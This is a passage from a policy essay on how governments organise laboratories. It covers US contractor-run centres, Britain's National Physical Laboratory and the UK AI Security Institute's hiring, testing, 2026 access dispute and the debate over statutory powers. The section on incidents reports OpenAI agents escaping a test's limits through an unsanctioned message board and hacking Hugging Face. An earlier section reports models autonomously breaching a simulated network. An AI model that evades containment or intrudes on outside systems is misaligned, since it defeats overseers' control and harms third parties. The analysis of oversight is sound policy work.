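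Each agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it repeatedly. The regulation encourages long relationships because continuity attracts good staff. Before each renewal the sponsor must review whether it still needs the work, whether anyone else could do it, and whether the centre is still objective, quick and cost-effective. An agency that sets up a centre also needs its own experts to judge the work. BRE's ministry had no such experts when it received the cladding results in 2002.

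Sponsors do not always follow these rules. In 2009 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had skipped the required assessment of who else could run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology operates. A sponsor that has worked with one operator for decades can easily come to treat the review as a formality.

### How contractor employment avoids pay limits

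Officials in the early Cold War wanted research organisations "free of the restrictions on the civil service", according to the *FFRDC Primer* (2025) by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs six of the centres. The operator employs the scientists and sets their salaries, and the government pays the operator for the work. Federal rules on pay and hiring mostly do not apply, though the sponsoring agency must still make sure that it pays only reasonable costs.

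Federal pay scales stop at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay limit for most government workers, and pay senior researchers at least five times as much.

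Even without a pay limit, a laboratory needs the money to pay higher salaries. The Federation cites the Software Engineering Institute, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per employee for all expenses, including offices and computers, so the institute cannot be paying most of its staff anything like an AI developer's salaries. To match those salaries, a sponsor would have to persuade Congress to fund them and defend them to its own civil servants.

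The Federation also mentions that some leading researchers own shares in private companies, which makes them harder for the government to employ. A contractor might be able to hire them more easily, but a tester with shares in an AI developer has the same conflict of interest with either employer. An AI evaluator would therefore need to apply shareholding rules as strictly to contractors' staff as to civil servants. Governments can also pay more without using contractors, as AISI does for the technical staff it recruits into the civil service.

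### Lincoln Laboratory under one university

MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department. The laboratory spent $1.36 billion of federal research money in the 2024 financial year. If something goes wrong, the department knows that MIT is responsible. Unlike the Turing's founders, MIT also has no co-owners who could block changes to how the laboratory works.

Congress limits how much staff time the Defense Department can buy from its ten centres each year. Gallo explains that the limit is meant to make officials prioritise work and to keep the centres within their purpose. Few of the institutions in the other cases had such a direct check on mission drift. But the limit does not cover work for other agencies, and it can be too strict. In 2018 defence officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that demand was well above the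 limit and they had to postpone work.

In 2022, GAO found that the department's central policy office for the centres did not receive yearly information on their performance, so it could not easily spot duplicated work or tell whether the centres still served the department's priorities. The agencies that sponsored individual centres might have known more. The finding concerned oversight of the centres as a group, not the quality of Lincoln's research.

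### Los Alamos and its three operators

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 31 May 2006, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Contract Transition Activities at Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The laboratory had serious problems in the last years of that period. Two computer hard drives went missing in 2000. In 2003 the Energy Department announced that it would open the contract to other bidders, citing weak business practices.

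In July 2004 the laboratory's director suspended operations because of safety and security problems, according to GAO (2005). Staff had mishandled classified data, and a laser had partly blinded a student. According to Gallo, the shutdown lasted seven months and cost $370 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, cut the university's fee for the year from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million. That $5.8 million cut was less than 2 percent of Gallo's figure for the cost of the shutdown.

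The next contract was to raise the annual fee from about $8 million to between $59 million and $79 million, according to Government Executive's *Energy boosts contractor share at Los Alamos* (2005). A fee of that size made the work attractive to large companies and gave the government more to withhold. The contract went to Los Alamos National Security, a company that the University of California formed with the engineering firms Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox and URS. It beat a group led by Lockheed and the University of Texas. The official who made the decision called the winning bid "technically superior" and said it had the lowest cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos*.

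Critics blamed the higher fees for squeezing the weapons laboratories' research budgets. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, thought the fees were unlikely to be the main cause of the financial changes. A federal official at Livermore, the California weapons laboratory that moved to a similar consortium, put the fee increase at about $35 million for 2011, a small share of the budget.

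Safety problems continued under the consortium. It made unauthorised changes to its procedures for handling radioactive waste, which contaminated workers and closed the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground waste store in New Mexico. The government cut the consortium's award fee by 90%, according to *Nuclear Contractor’s Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent* by the watchdog group POGO. POGO had asked for a cut of at least half and wanted the government to consider new bids for the contract. Nine workers were later hurt during routine maintenance of an electrical substation.

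In 2018 the government replaced the consortium because of its performance and safety record, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contracting* (2020). The new operator, Triad National Security, brought together the nonprofit research organisation Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and, once again, the University of California. Triad failed to earn nearly 45% of its possible award fee for 2019, mainly because of safety, Leone (2020) reported in *NNSA Cites Frustrations With Kansas City, Los Alamos in 2019 Contractor Evaluations*. In GAO's second review of the contract, *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, auditors thought Triad was improving in safety and other areas but still faced challenges.

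These results are poor evidence for or against private companies, because the University of California took part under every contract and serious problems occurred under each of the first two. A new operator also normally inherits the buildings, the hazards and most of the staff. The Energy Department concluded in 2009 that new contractors at its laboratories had in most cases done no better than the old ones. A competition took about 18 months of officials' time, and each bidder spent $3–5 million. Supporters of competition argue that the threat of losing a contract disciplines operators even when they keep it, which is plausible but hard to measure.

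### What the contract costs in accountability

The Energy Department has never settled on the right level of supervision for its laboratories. GAO has listed the department's contract management as a high risk for waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s, although it narrowed the warning in 2009. In 2013, three think tanks from different parts of the political spectrum complained that hundreds of officials at the laboratories were double-checking decisions that managers should make. Both complaints may be right, because officials can approve many purchases and travel plans and still miss a change in how a laboratory packs its waste.

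The alternative is to rely on the contractor's own reports. Since 2002 the department has moved towards having laboratories collect the information on their performance and officials assess it. This avoids duplicate work, but a government without its own sources learns of a problem only if the contractor finds and reports it. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit body that studies government, urged the department to check that each laboratory's system could detect problems before they did harm.

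The contract also changes how politicians can pressure scientists. In 1953 Sinclair Weeks could demand Allen Astin's resignation because Astin ran a government bureau. The director of a contractor-run laboratory works for the operator, so a minister would have to persuade the operator to act. This gives the director some protection, especially if the operator is a university that would be embarrassed to dismiss a scientist for an unwelcome result.

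A minister can still put pressure on a contractor-run laboratory by threatening its funding. At Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, 70% of the operator's fee depended on performance. Officials can judge a weapons laboratory's safety and delivery on fairly clear evidence. But if a ministry paid the operator of an AI evaluator this way, it could mark the operator down for findings that upset an important developer, and call the problem poor cooperation with industry. A fixed fee would be safer for an evaluator, with an independent scientific panel to judge the quality of its tests.

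### Why Britain hired Serco to run NPL

NPL maintains Britain's standards for measuring time, length, mass and other physical properties. The government kept the laboratory but had Serco, an outsourcing company, run it from 1 October 1995. Ian Lang, the minister responsible, told Parliament that Serco offered better value than either its nearest competitor or keeping NPL as a government agency (Hansard (1995)). He also expected private managers to bring "additional commercial freedoms and skills". Nearly all the staff moved to Serco, which used AEA Technology and Loughborough University as subcontractors.

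Serco received £1.55 million at the start but no separate fee for managing the laboratory (Hansard). The government paid Serco for the work it ordered, at a rate agreed in advance, and Serco had incentives to find other customers and cut costs. The government could end the five-year contract early without penalty (Hansard, 1996). Lang asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to advise on NPL's long-term capability and standing, to guard against a decline in the science. Astin's Bureau had similar help from its Visiting Committee.

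The best evidence on the early years is Whelan's *Management of scientific institutions NPL 1995–98* (2000), which is based on interviews at the end of 1998. Whelan found that better planning and management had cut the cost of research and of running the site, and that freer recruitment had brought in younger scientists with new ideas. He found no loss of scientific quality or international standing and no serious fall in morale. But the laboratory's culture had changed little, and it was still not responsive enough to customers. Three years is also a short time in measurement science, where the effects of neglecting a field might take a decade to show.

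A 2011 report by CentreForum, a think tank close to the Liberal Democrats, found that NPL's income from other customers had also grown, by 16% a year since 2004 (Research Professional News, *Time to consider privatising research labs, argues report*, 2011). CentreForum wanted the government to consider private ownership or management for more of its laboratories. Imran Khan of the Campaign for Science and Engineering warned that such decisions were very hard to reverse.

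In 1998 the government signed a separate 25-year contract for NPL's new buildings with Laser, a company owned jointly by Serco and the builder John Laing. Laser was to build and manage more than 400 laboratories. The planned cost was about £96 million, according to the National Audit Office's *The Termination of the PFI Contract for the National Physical Laboratory* (2006). The designs had faults, and the government eventually ended the contract.

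Building, a trade magazine, reports that the auditors criticised the companies for not testing important features before construction and for being slow to act on warnings from the government's experts. They also criticised the ministry, which had not settled its own concerns about the design because it wanted the cost to stay "unambiguously with the private sector". Officials knew enough to intervene but feared that doing so would make them liable. A ministry that hires a contractor to test AI models could be equally reluctant to question a weak test, because doing so might make it responsible for the result.

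### Why the government took NPL back

In November 2012 David Willetts, the science minister, announced that he would not extend Serco's contract to run the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) beyond March 2014. In *Future operation of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL)*, Willetts (2012) described NPL as one of the three best measurement institutes in the world and did not say Serco had run it badly. He wanted stronger science, closer ties with universities, a postgraduate institute and better use of spare space on the site. He thought academic partners would need a long-term stake in the laboratory, which a fixed-term contract could not give them.

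Finding those partners took longer than planned, and Serco's contract was extended by up to a year (Serco's *National Physical Laboratory contract extension* (2014)). On 1 January 2015 the business department took ownership of NPL Management Limited, the company through which Serco had run the laboratory (the government's *Future operation of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL)*). Staff kept the same employer. The change was easier than Khan had feared because the government had kept the buildings and the contract had an end date, neither of which was true of BRE's sale.

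The universities of Surrey and Strathclyde became partners in March 2015 and promised £10 million over five years for joint research centres, regional hubs and the postgraduate institute, according to the University of Surrey's *Launch of new partnership arrangement for future operation* (2015). Willetts had suggested a joint venture in which universities might own part of NPL. Instead, the government owned the company and the universities invested as partners. This gave NPL academic links without giving universities the control that five of them had over the Turing.

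By July 2026 more than 300 students had completed doctorates through the postgraduate institute, according to NPL's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026). That met one of Willetts's aims, but it does not show whether NPL's science or its service to industry improved after Serco left. NPL also runs the UK Telecoms Lab, where network operators and suppliers can test the security of new equipment before using it. NPL is still a company, although the government owns it and a minister presents its accounts to Parliament. An AI safety body could take the same form if ministers wanted a separate employer without an outside contractor.

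### One operator or several

Having several institutions run a laboratory can work. Associated Universities, a nonprofit corporation founded by a group of universities, has run the National Radio Astronomy Observatory since 1956. The four owners of the Los Alamos consortium formed one company, which signed a single contract and lost most of its fee when the waste procedures failed. The University of California was the only operator of Los Alamos during the 2004 shutdown, so having a single operator did not guarantee safety either.

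The more important difference from the Turing is that governments could change who ran these laboratories. The Energy Department could replace the operator of Los Alamos when the contract ended, and the British government could let Serco's contract run out. At the Turing, only the founders could give up their privileges. A government that wants several universities in an AI safety body could have them form one organisation, with a single head and a contract that expires.

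A single operator still makes it easier to find out who is responsible and leaves fewer outside interests to check. An AI evaluator run by four partners would have to check each of them for ties to developers. Engineering companies brought experience of hazardous sites to Los Alamos, but their nearest equivalents in AI are cloud providers and consultancies, many of which do business with the companies whose models need testing.

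### Proposals for a contractor-run AI laboratory

Several American proposals would use this form for AI. Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021) reports that Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI recommended this form in 2021 as the starting point for a national research cloud, which would give academics computing power and data. The Federation's proposal, which focuses much more on evaluation, would have the Commerce Department sponsor a National AI Laboratory to develop ways of measuring AI models, test them for security risks, and support standards and export policy.

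The Federation describes a prototype laboratory and a full one. The prototype, with dozens of researchers, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about the scale of the cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs for NIST. The full laboratory would be closer in scale to the Software Engineering Institute. Higher pay is a large part of the argument, but the Federation also expects researchers to accept less than industry offers in return for working on important problems and being free to publish. An evaluator could offer researchers only some of that freedom to publish.

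The smaller version would struggle to pay competitively. The cybersecurity centre spent $23.6 million in the 2024 financial year. On that budget, forty researchers at $500,000 each would cost $20 million, leaving only $3.6 million for computing, managers and support staff. The Federation expects computing for evaluations to cost millions of dollars a year.

Setting up a new centre is slow. NIST's cybersecurity centre took 17 months from the first public notice in April 2013 to the award of the contract. An existing centre might start sooner, but the Federation argues that none has the right mission. The Software Engineering Institute, for example, works mainly for the Defense Department. A sponsor that wants to change a centre's basic purpose must also go through the same steps as for a new one.

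Commerce would also have to show that existing organisations could not meet the need. Companies that sell technical services to the government have long argued that these centres take work that private firms could do. The Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, accepted much of this argument in 2016 but saw sound reasons to keep some work at the centres, such as when it involves conflicts of interest or access to companies' confidential information. Both reasons are unusually strong for frontier AI. Commerce would still need to define the work carefully, because a laboratory that invented new tests would qualify more easily than one that only ran them. The original 1967 criteria excluded organisations that mainly did routine testing, according to NCSES's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*, and the current rules still require a special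 research or development need.

A more basic weakness of the proposed mission is that the laboratory, like US CAISI, would both test American models for dangers and help American companies sell them abroad. Its special access would not extend to companies' unreleased models, because the regulation gives a centre no power to demand them. To test those models, the laboratory would still need voluntary access or a new law.

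The Federation wants US CAISI to oversee the laboratory, which would satisfy the rule that a sponsor must have its own experts. But the laboratory would hire from the same pool as US CAISI at higher salaries, and might well recruit the people meant to supervise it. Another Federation publication, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes enlarging US CAISI itself and having it test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, which would avoid this problem. The government would then control the work directly, but federal pay and hiring rules would apply.

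The existing national laboratories are plausible alternatives because their staff have security clearances and experience of dangerous technology. But the US government is pressing them to work with frontier AI companies on scientific research, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. A laboratory that depends on a developer's model for research would be badly placed to judge that model. It could still help with specialist tests, such as those on nuclear weapons, while another body reached the overall judgement.

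Contractor-run laboratories can also work for a regulator. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The aviation agency uses a research centre that MITRE has run since 1990. An AI regulator could similarly hire testers through a contractor and leave the decision to block a model to its own officials, provided enough of them understood the tests.

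## The UK's AI Security Institute

Contractor-run laboratories avoid civil service pay and hiring rules by keeping scientists off the government payroll. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead employs its testers as civil servants, hired and paid under special terms. AISI gained staff and influence quickly, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In the autumn of 2026, it lost early access to new American models for more than two weeks because another government had asked the companies to withhold them.

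### From taskforce to directorate

In March 2023 the British government published a White Paper on AI regulation. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, later conceded in evidence to a parliamentary committee that the paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. He said much of the government's effort since then had gone into a taskforce, a safety institute and an international summit.

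Rishi Sunak's government announced the taskforce that April with £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it had no legal identity separate from the ministry.

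The taskforce could start very quickly because it needed no act of Parliament, charter or board, and could use the department's money and legal authority from the first day. But without an act, ministers could also change the body without going to Parliament. Within three years they had renamed the institute, narrowed its remit and moved it to another department.

The promises of access were equally informal. Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons science committee, described the summit's result as "an agreement that developers would submit new models" to the institute (Wired-Gov). In 2024, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, his committee reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access. This would require no new law, but a government that depends on developers'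 goodwill has an obvious reason not to do it.

### Why the government did not use the Turing

Britain already had a national AI institute, the Alan Turing Institute, that wanted to advise ministers. The government does not seem to have publicly explained why it built a new body instead. The critical five-year review of the Turing cannot have been the reason, because the review panel started work in May 2023, a month after the government announced the taskforce.

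The likely reasons include the founders' vetoes at the Turing, its part-time senior researchers, its neglect of language models and its slow advice to government. The heads of the leading AI developers had also made their promises to the prime minister, so it was natural to put the testers close to him.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for building the taskforce outside the Turing. The Turing's defence programme had worked with the intelligence agencies since 2017, and the institute employed full-time research engineers. The government could have put the taskforce in a separate unit there, with its own staff and security rules. But that unit would still have answered to the Turing's board, and in 2024 and 2025 it would have been caught up in the institute's job cuts, staff complaints and quarrel with ministers. Building the taskforce elsewhere looks right in hindsight, whatever the original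 reasons.

### AISI's place in government, leaders and budget

When Burnham moved AISI to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, he also created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. According to the government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the new office includes an AI Taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, that runs the government's overall AI strategy. At the end of November, the footer of AISI's website still listed AISI as part of the department that Burnham had abolished.

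The business department took on AI adoption and frontier technologies, and the culture department took on a team that builds AI tools for government. Ball doubted that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee much of this from day to day. The Institute for Government, a think tank, regretted the loss of a department that had brought related policies together with "clear logic". A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October.

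The reorganisation may have made AISI harder for Parliament to reach. AISI is now outside the business department, which the Commons business committee formally oversees. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, complained about AISI's response to a meeting request in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter to AISI. The committee had asked for a meeting in July. AISI took almost two months to reply, then offered a date when MPs would be away at party conferences. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work" with Parliament. AISI has no board or founding law, so questions from MPs are one of the few outside checks on it.

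AISI's directors are Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who previously worked at OpenAI, was its full-time chief technology officer and also the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026. She gave up both posts for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

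Leung's two full-time roles were a poor combination. As an adviser, she worked on economic growth, and Narayan credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants companies to build data centres. So one of the people responsible for testing developers' models was also helping to attract investment from the AI industry. Nothing suggests that this affected a test, and her adviser role gave AISI direct access to the prime minister. But a developer unhappy with a result would have known that someone at AISI also wanted it to invest in data centres.

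AISI has put its funding at £66 million a year. Weatherall gives its allocation in the 2025 spending review as a little over £200 million. The autumn Budget of 2026 added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), gives no separate figure for AISI, so it would be wrong to treat the £500 million as AISI's budget.

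### How AISI hires

British law requires the civil service to choose staff on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission enforces this rule and can allow exceptions. It granted AISI an exception, and in January 2026 described it as support for urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority. With such an exception, a manager can offer a job to a researcher who is about to leave a company, without first advertising the post and waiting for applications.

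The special terms also cover pay. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, combining an ordinary civil service salary with a technical allowance. For the most senior posts, the allowance made up more than half the total. AISI still can't compete with companies on pay. The Federation of American Scientists' figures imply that American AI developers pay senior researchers several times AISI's top salary.

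Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, says AISI has "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also consider AISI effective at bringing top technical people into government despite its lower salaries. The work itself is probably much of the reason, since very few employers can offer a researcher access to unreleased models from several rival companies and a chance to brief the prime minister. If AISI lost that access, it would probably soon have trouble hiring.

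Hiring without open competition has drawbacks, because frontier AI research is a small field in which many people know one another, and outsiders cannot tell whether a better candidate would have applied. Under the Commission's general principles, appointments of this kind normally last no more than two years. Fixed terms suit a subject in which expertise goes out of date quickly, but people then leave just as they have learned how the tests and the government work.

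AISI does not seem to publish turnover figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether it loses staff faster than other government laboratories. It would be useful to know how many leave for companies they tested, because a tester who hopes to work for a developer soon has a reason to be lenient with it, much as BRE's staff wanted to please their clients.

AISI's staff are subject to the ordinary civil service rules on conflicts of interest. They must declare their interests, and the government can delay or restrict the jobs they take after leaving. It is less clear how AISI deals with a tester who still owns shares in a former employer. The obvious remedy is to keep the tester away from that company's models, but those are often the models they understand best. Hogarth's case was simpler because, when he took charge of the taskforce, he agreed to sell his holdings in companies building such models.

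A recent case outside AISI suggests how much trouble such moves can cause. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds AI research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping out of certain decisions. For an evaluator, some surely are, at least when they involve anyone who decides how serious a finding is.

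### What AISI produces

AISI mainly tests models before release and reports its findings privately to their developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the old department's annual report, say that these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers can then fix them before the public gets the model, which is a real benefit, but outsiders cannot judge how serious the vulnerabilities were or whether the companies fixed them all.

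AISI also publishes some results about named models. On 1 December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. They did so in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026). An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. Until April, no model had beaten even a smaller, weakly defended network at AISI.

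AISI kept its test networks and ran successive models against them. This comparison is more useful than any single result because AISI could use it to tell ministers how fast the danger was growing.

AISI stated the limits of this result. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result therefore shows what the models could do for an attacker who had removed their safeguards and already had a foothold, not that an ordinary customer could break into a well-defended company. Admitting the mistake also made the rest of AISI's report easier to believe, and BRE might have learned from that example.

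Several other national institutes, including the American one, use AISI's Inspect, a free set of tools for building and running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the standard for governments, companies and charities. Shared tools make it easier for one laboratory to repeat another's test, but a flaw in Inspect could produce the same mistake in several countries at once.

Some of AISI's work is closer to academic research. Its study of how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science* in December 2025, included experiments with nearly 77,000 participants. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes technical guidance that AISI published in October 2026 on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models.

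AISI's most visible advice to ministers is the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), from its two directors. Burnham asked AISI to publish it on 30 November, the day he told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". AISI said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

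In 2002, a ministry received BRE's warning about cladding and did nothing with it. The prime minister, by contrast, led his evidence to Parliament with AISI's warning, which is the best argument for putting an evaluator at the centre of government. But AISI published the letter because the prime minister wanted it published. If the directors had written that one of his policies was dangerous, they would have had no independent right to publish it.

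### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025. The government said AISI would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI.

Critics could reasonably see the timing of the name change as political. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and the new American administration disliked talk of AI safety. On the day of the change, the British government also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so the same department was testing the company's models and seeking business benefits from it.

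Even so, the change narrowed the institute's focus more than it shifted its mission. The 2023 taskforce had worked on misuse and loss of control from the start, and the new name described that work fairly well. A body with about a hundred technical staff also has to leave some harms to others. Discrimination by a bank's software, for example, is a matter for existing regulators, who can demand information from the bank.

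The persuasion study came out ten months after the name change, so AISI had not abandoned every question about AI's effects on society. But a minister damaged its independence by deciding, without a vote or a published scientific case, which harms it should leave alone. His successor could do the same with a more important risk. The Turing's staff saw that same year how quickly a minister's letter could change their work.

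AISI's mission is now more likely to drift because people keep giving it new jobs. Burnham has asked it to prepare international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, and has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to developers. It also leads an international fund for alignment research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it could help British firms that sell AI testing, set requirements for government purchases of it, and lead research on identifying and tracing AI agents. They concede that supporting the industry would require a political decision to widen its mandate.

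Each of these jobs is sensible, as most of the Turing's were. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, and say it should avoid funding research, which it already does through the alignment fund. Building up an industry of private testers is the riskiest suggestion, because it would give AISI an interest in the success of firms whose work it might later need to criticise.

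### The access dispute of 2026

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished reviewing them. The companies appear to have complied, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe access as "restored" after 17 days. The published accounts describe a request, not a legal order, but a company that needs permits, contracts and political goodwill at home has little reason to refuse.

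In the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on governments to "pace the frontier", or slow development of the most capable models. His support for outside scrutiny, which may be sincere, did not guarantee that a foreign evaluator would see Anthropic's next model when the American government objected.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with it, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The White House and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force had already said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so American policy on AI safety was becoming less hostile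 in other ways too.

The administration may understandably have wanted to examine dangerous cyber abilities before any other government, even an ally, learned of them. But a 17-day delay could use up the developer's whole pre-release testing period, and AISI would then see the model at about the same time as its first customers.

During the dispute, AISI could still test models already on sale. It also needed no permission to test models that anyone can download, such as the Chinese ones it had compared with closed models earlier in the year. In those cases AISI is in the same position as the National Bureau of Standards, which could obtain a packet of battery additive for itself. The dispute affected only unreleased models, but those are the ones AISI was set up to examine.

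AISI had always known that a company might refuse access, but now a government could ask several companies to refuse at once. AISI had spent three years building good relations with each developer, but these offered little protection against such a request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted and should develop other kinds of work. This is a sensible precaution, though much of that work would be less valuable if AISI fell behind on what the newest models can do.

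### The case for statutory powers

A month after the dispute ended, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. The MPs praised AISI's "invaluable work" and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation behind it. But they pointed out that cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

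The third gap the committee listed is the lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. If AISI found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the developer considered its safeguards good enough, AISI could argue with the company and warn ministers. Ministers could then ask the company to wait, but they have no power designed to compel it if it declined. Better access alone would help AISI understand such a danger without giving anyone in Britain the power to stop it.

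Incidents inside companies raise a similar problem. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In her letter to Narayan, Onwurah asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. An evaluator can't discover an event like this by testing a finished model, so it has to hear about it from the company. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia.

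Others had already asked for a law. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" on AI safety, and attributed this to fear of impeding growth (Parallel Parliament (2026)). In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI safety law and a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott (2026)). By early December even Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, was saying that testing before release should become the norm.

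It is less clear that a law would have solved the September dispute. The committee itself noted that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's legal reach. Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain (Constantin). For example, a law could bar companies from selling a new model there until AISI has had three weeks to test it.

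Under such a law, the White House could still have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait. The companies would then have had to delay their British launches, which would have given them a commercial reason to object. AISI would also have been guaranteed its three weeks before British customers got the model. But it would not have seen the model any sooner than Washington wanted. The law also would not have covered a model that a company used only inside its own American offices, where some of the worst accidents could happen.

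### The case against

In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test models before release. His main worry was that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" by legislating. He said no country could pass such a law on its own. He argued that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

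Reynolds's phrase can refer to two losses. Developers might stop selling their best models in Britain, which would hurt British businesses and public services, or they might keep selling there but stop giving AISI early access. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear a new regulator could cause the second loss.

Companies seem unlikely to stop selling in Britain altogether, since the leading developers still sell their models in the EU, where the AI Act imposes legal duties on them. They might launch later in Britain, and a delay matters when models change so quickly. A duty only to report serious incidents would give them much less reason to avoid the British market than a ban on selling models before they are tested.

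The fear about early access is better founded. At present a developer can show AISI an unfinished model, explain its weak points and ask for help. If the same findings could lead to a fine or a delayed launch, the company's lawyers would want to approve each conversation. The developer might supply only what the law required, on the last permitted day, and AISI could end up with less information than it gets now, despite having a firmer right to it.

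Legal powers can also slow an evaluator down. A company may challenge a demand in court, and an evaluator that expects a challenge will spend more time documenting its methods and less time developing new ones. AISI would benefit from some of that discipline, since better records might have saved the National Bureau of Standards and BRE some trouble. But tests of frontier models change every few months, so a procedure set by Parliament or a court could be out of date before anyone used it.

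If AISI were both tester and regulator, it would also have a reason to defend its past approvals, as in construction. Developers would be less willing to discuss problems they only half understand with people who could punish them for those problems.

This last objection applies mainly to giving the powers to AISI itself. Australia plans to let a separate regulator impose penalties and leave the testing to its institute. Britain could do the same, and the regulator could demand a model that a developer had refused to lend. Companies deal every day with governments that both help and regulate them. Some officials would probably still say that companies will not distinguish AISI from the regulator, because both would be part of the same government, and that may be true for a while.

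The opponents argue more persuasively against a broad law than a narrow one. There is little evidence that modest duties, such as reporting serious incidents or giving AISI a minimum period before a British launch, would make AISI lose its early access. There is evidence that voluntary access can disappear even without a British law, because the events of September came from American policy and British restraint did not prevent them.

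### Where legislation stands in December 2026

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, no British law requires a developer to give AISI a model. On 12 October 2026 Narayan said that the government would legislate "wherever necessary", but did not say what would count as necessary. In an interview eight weeks later, Reynolds ruled out, for now, a duty to test models before release. Narayan works partly in Reynolds's department, though AISI is no longer part of it.

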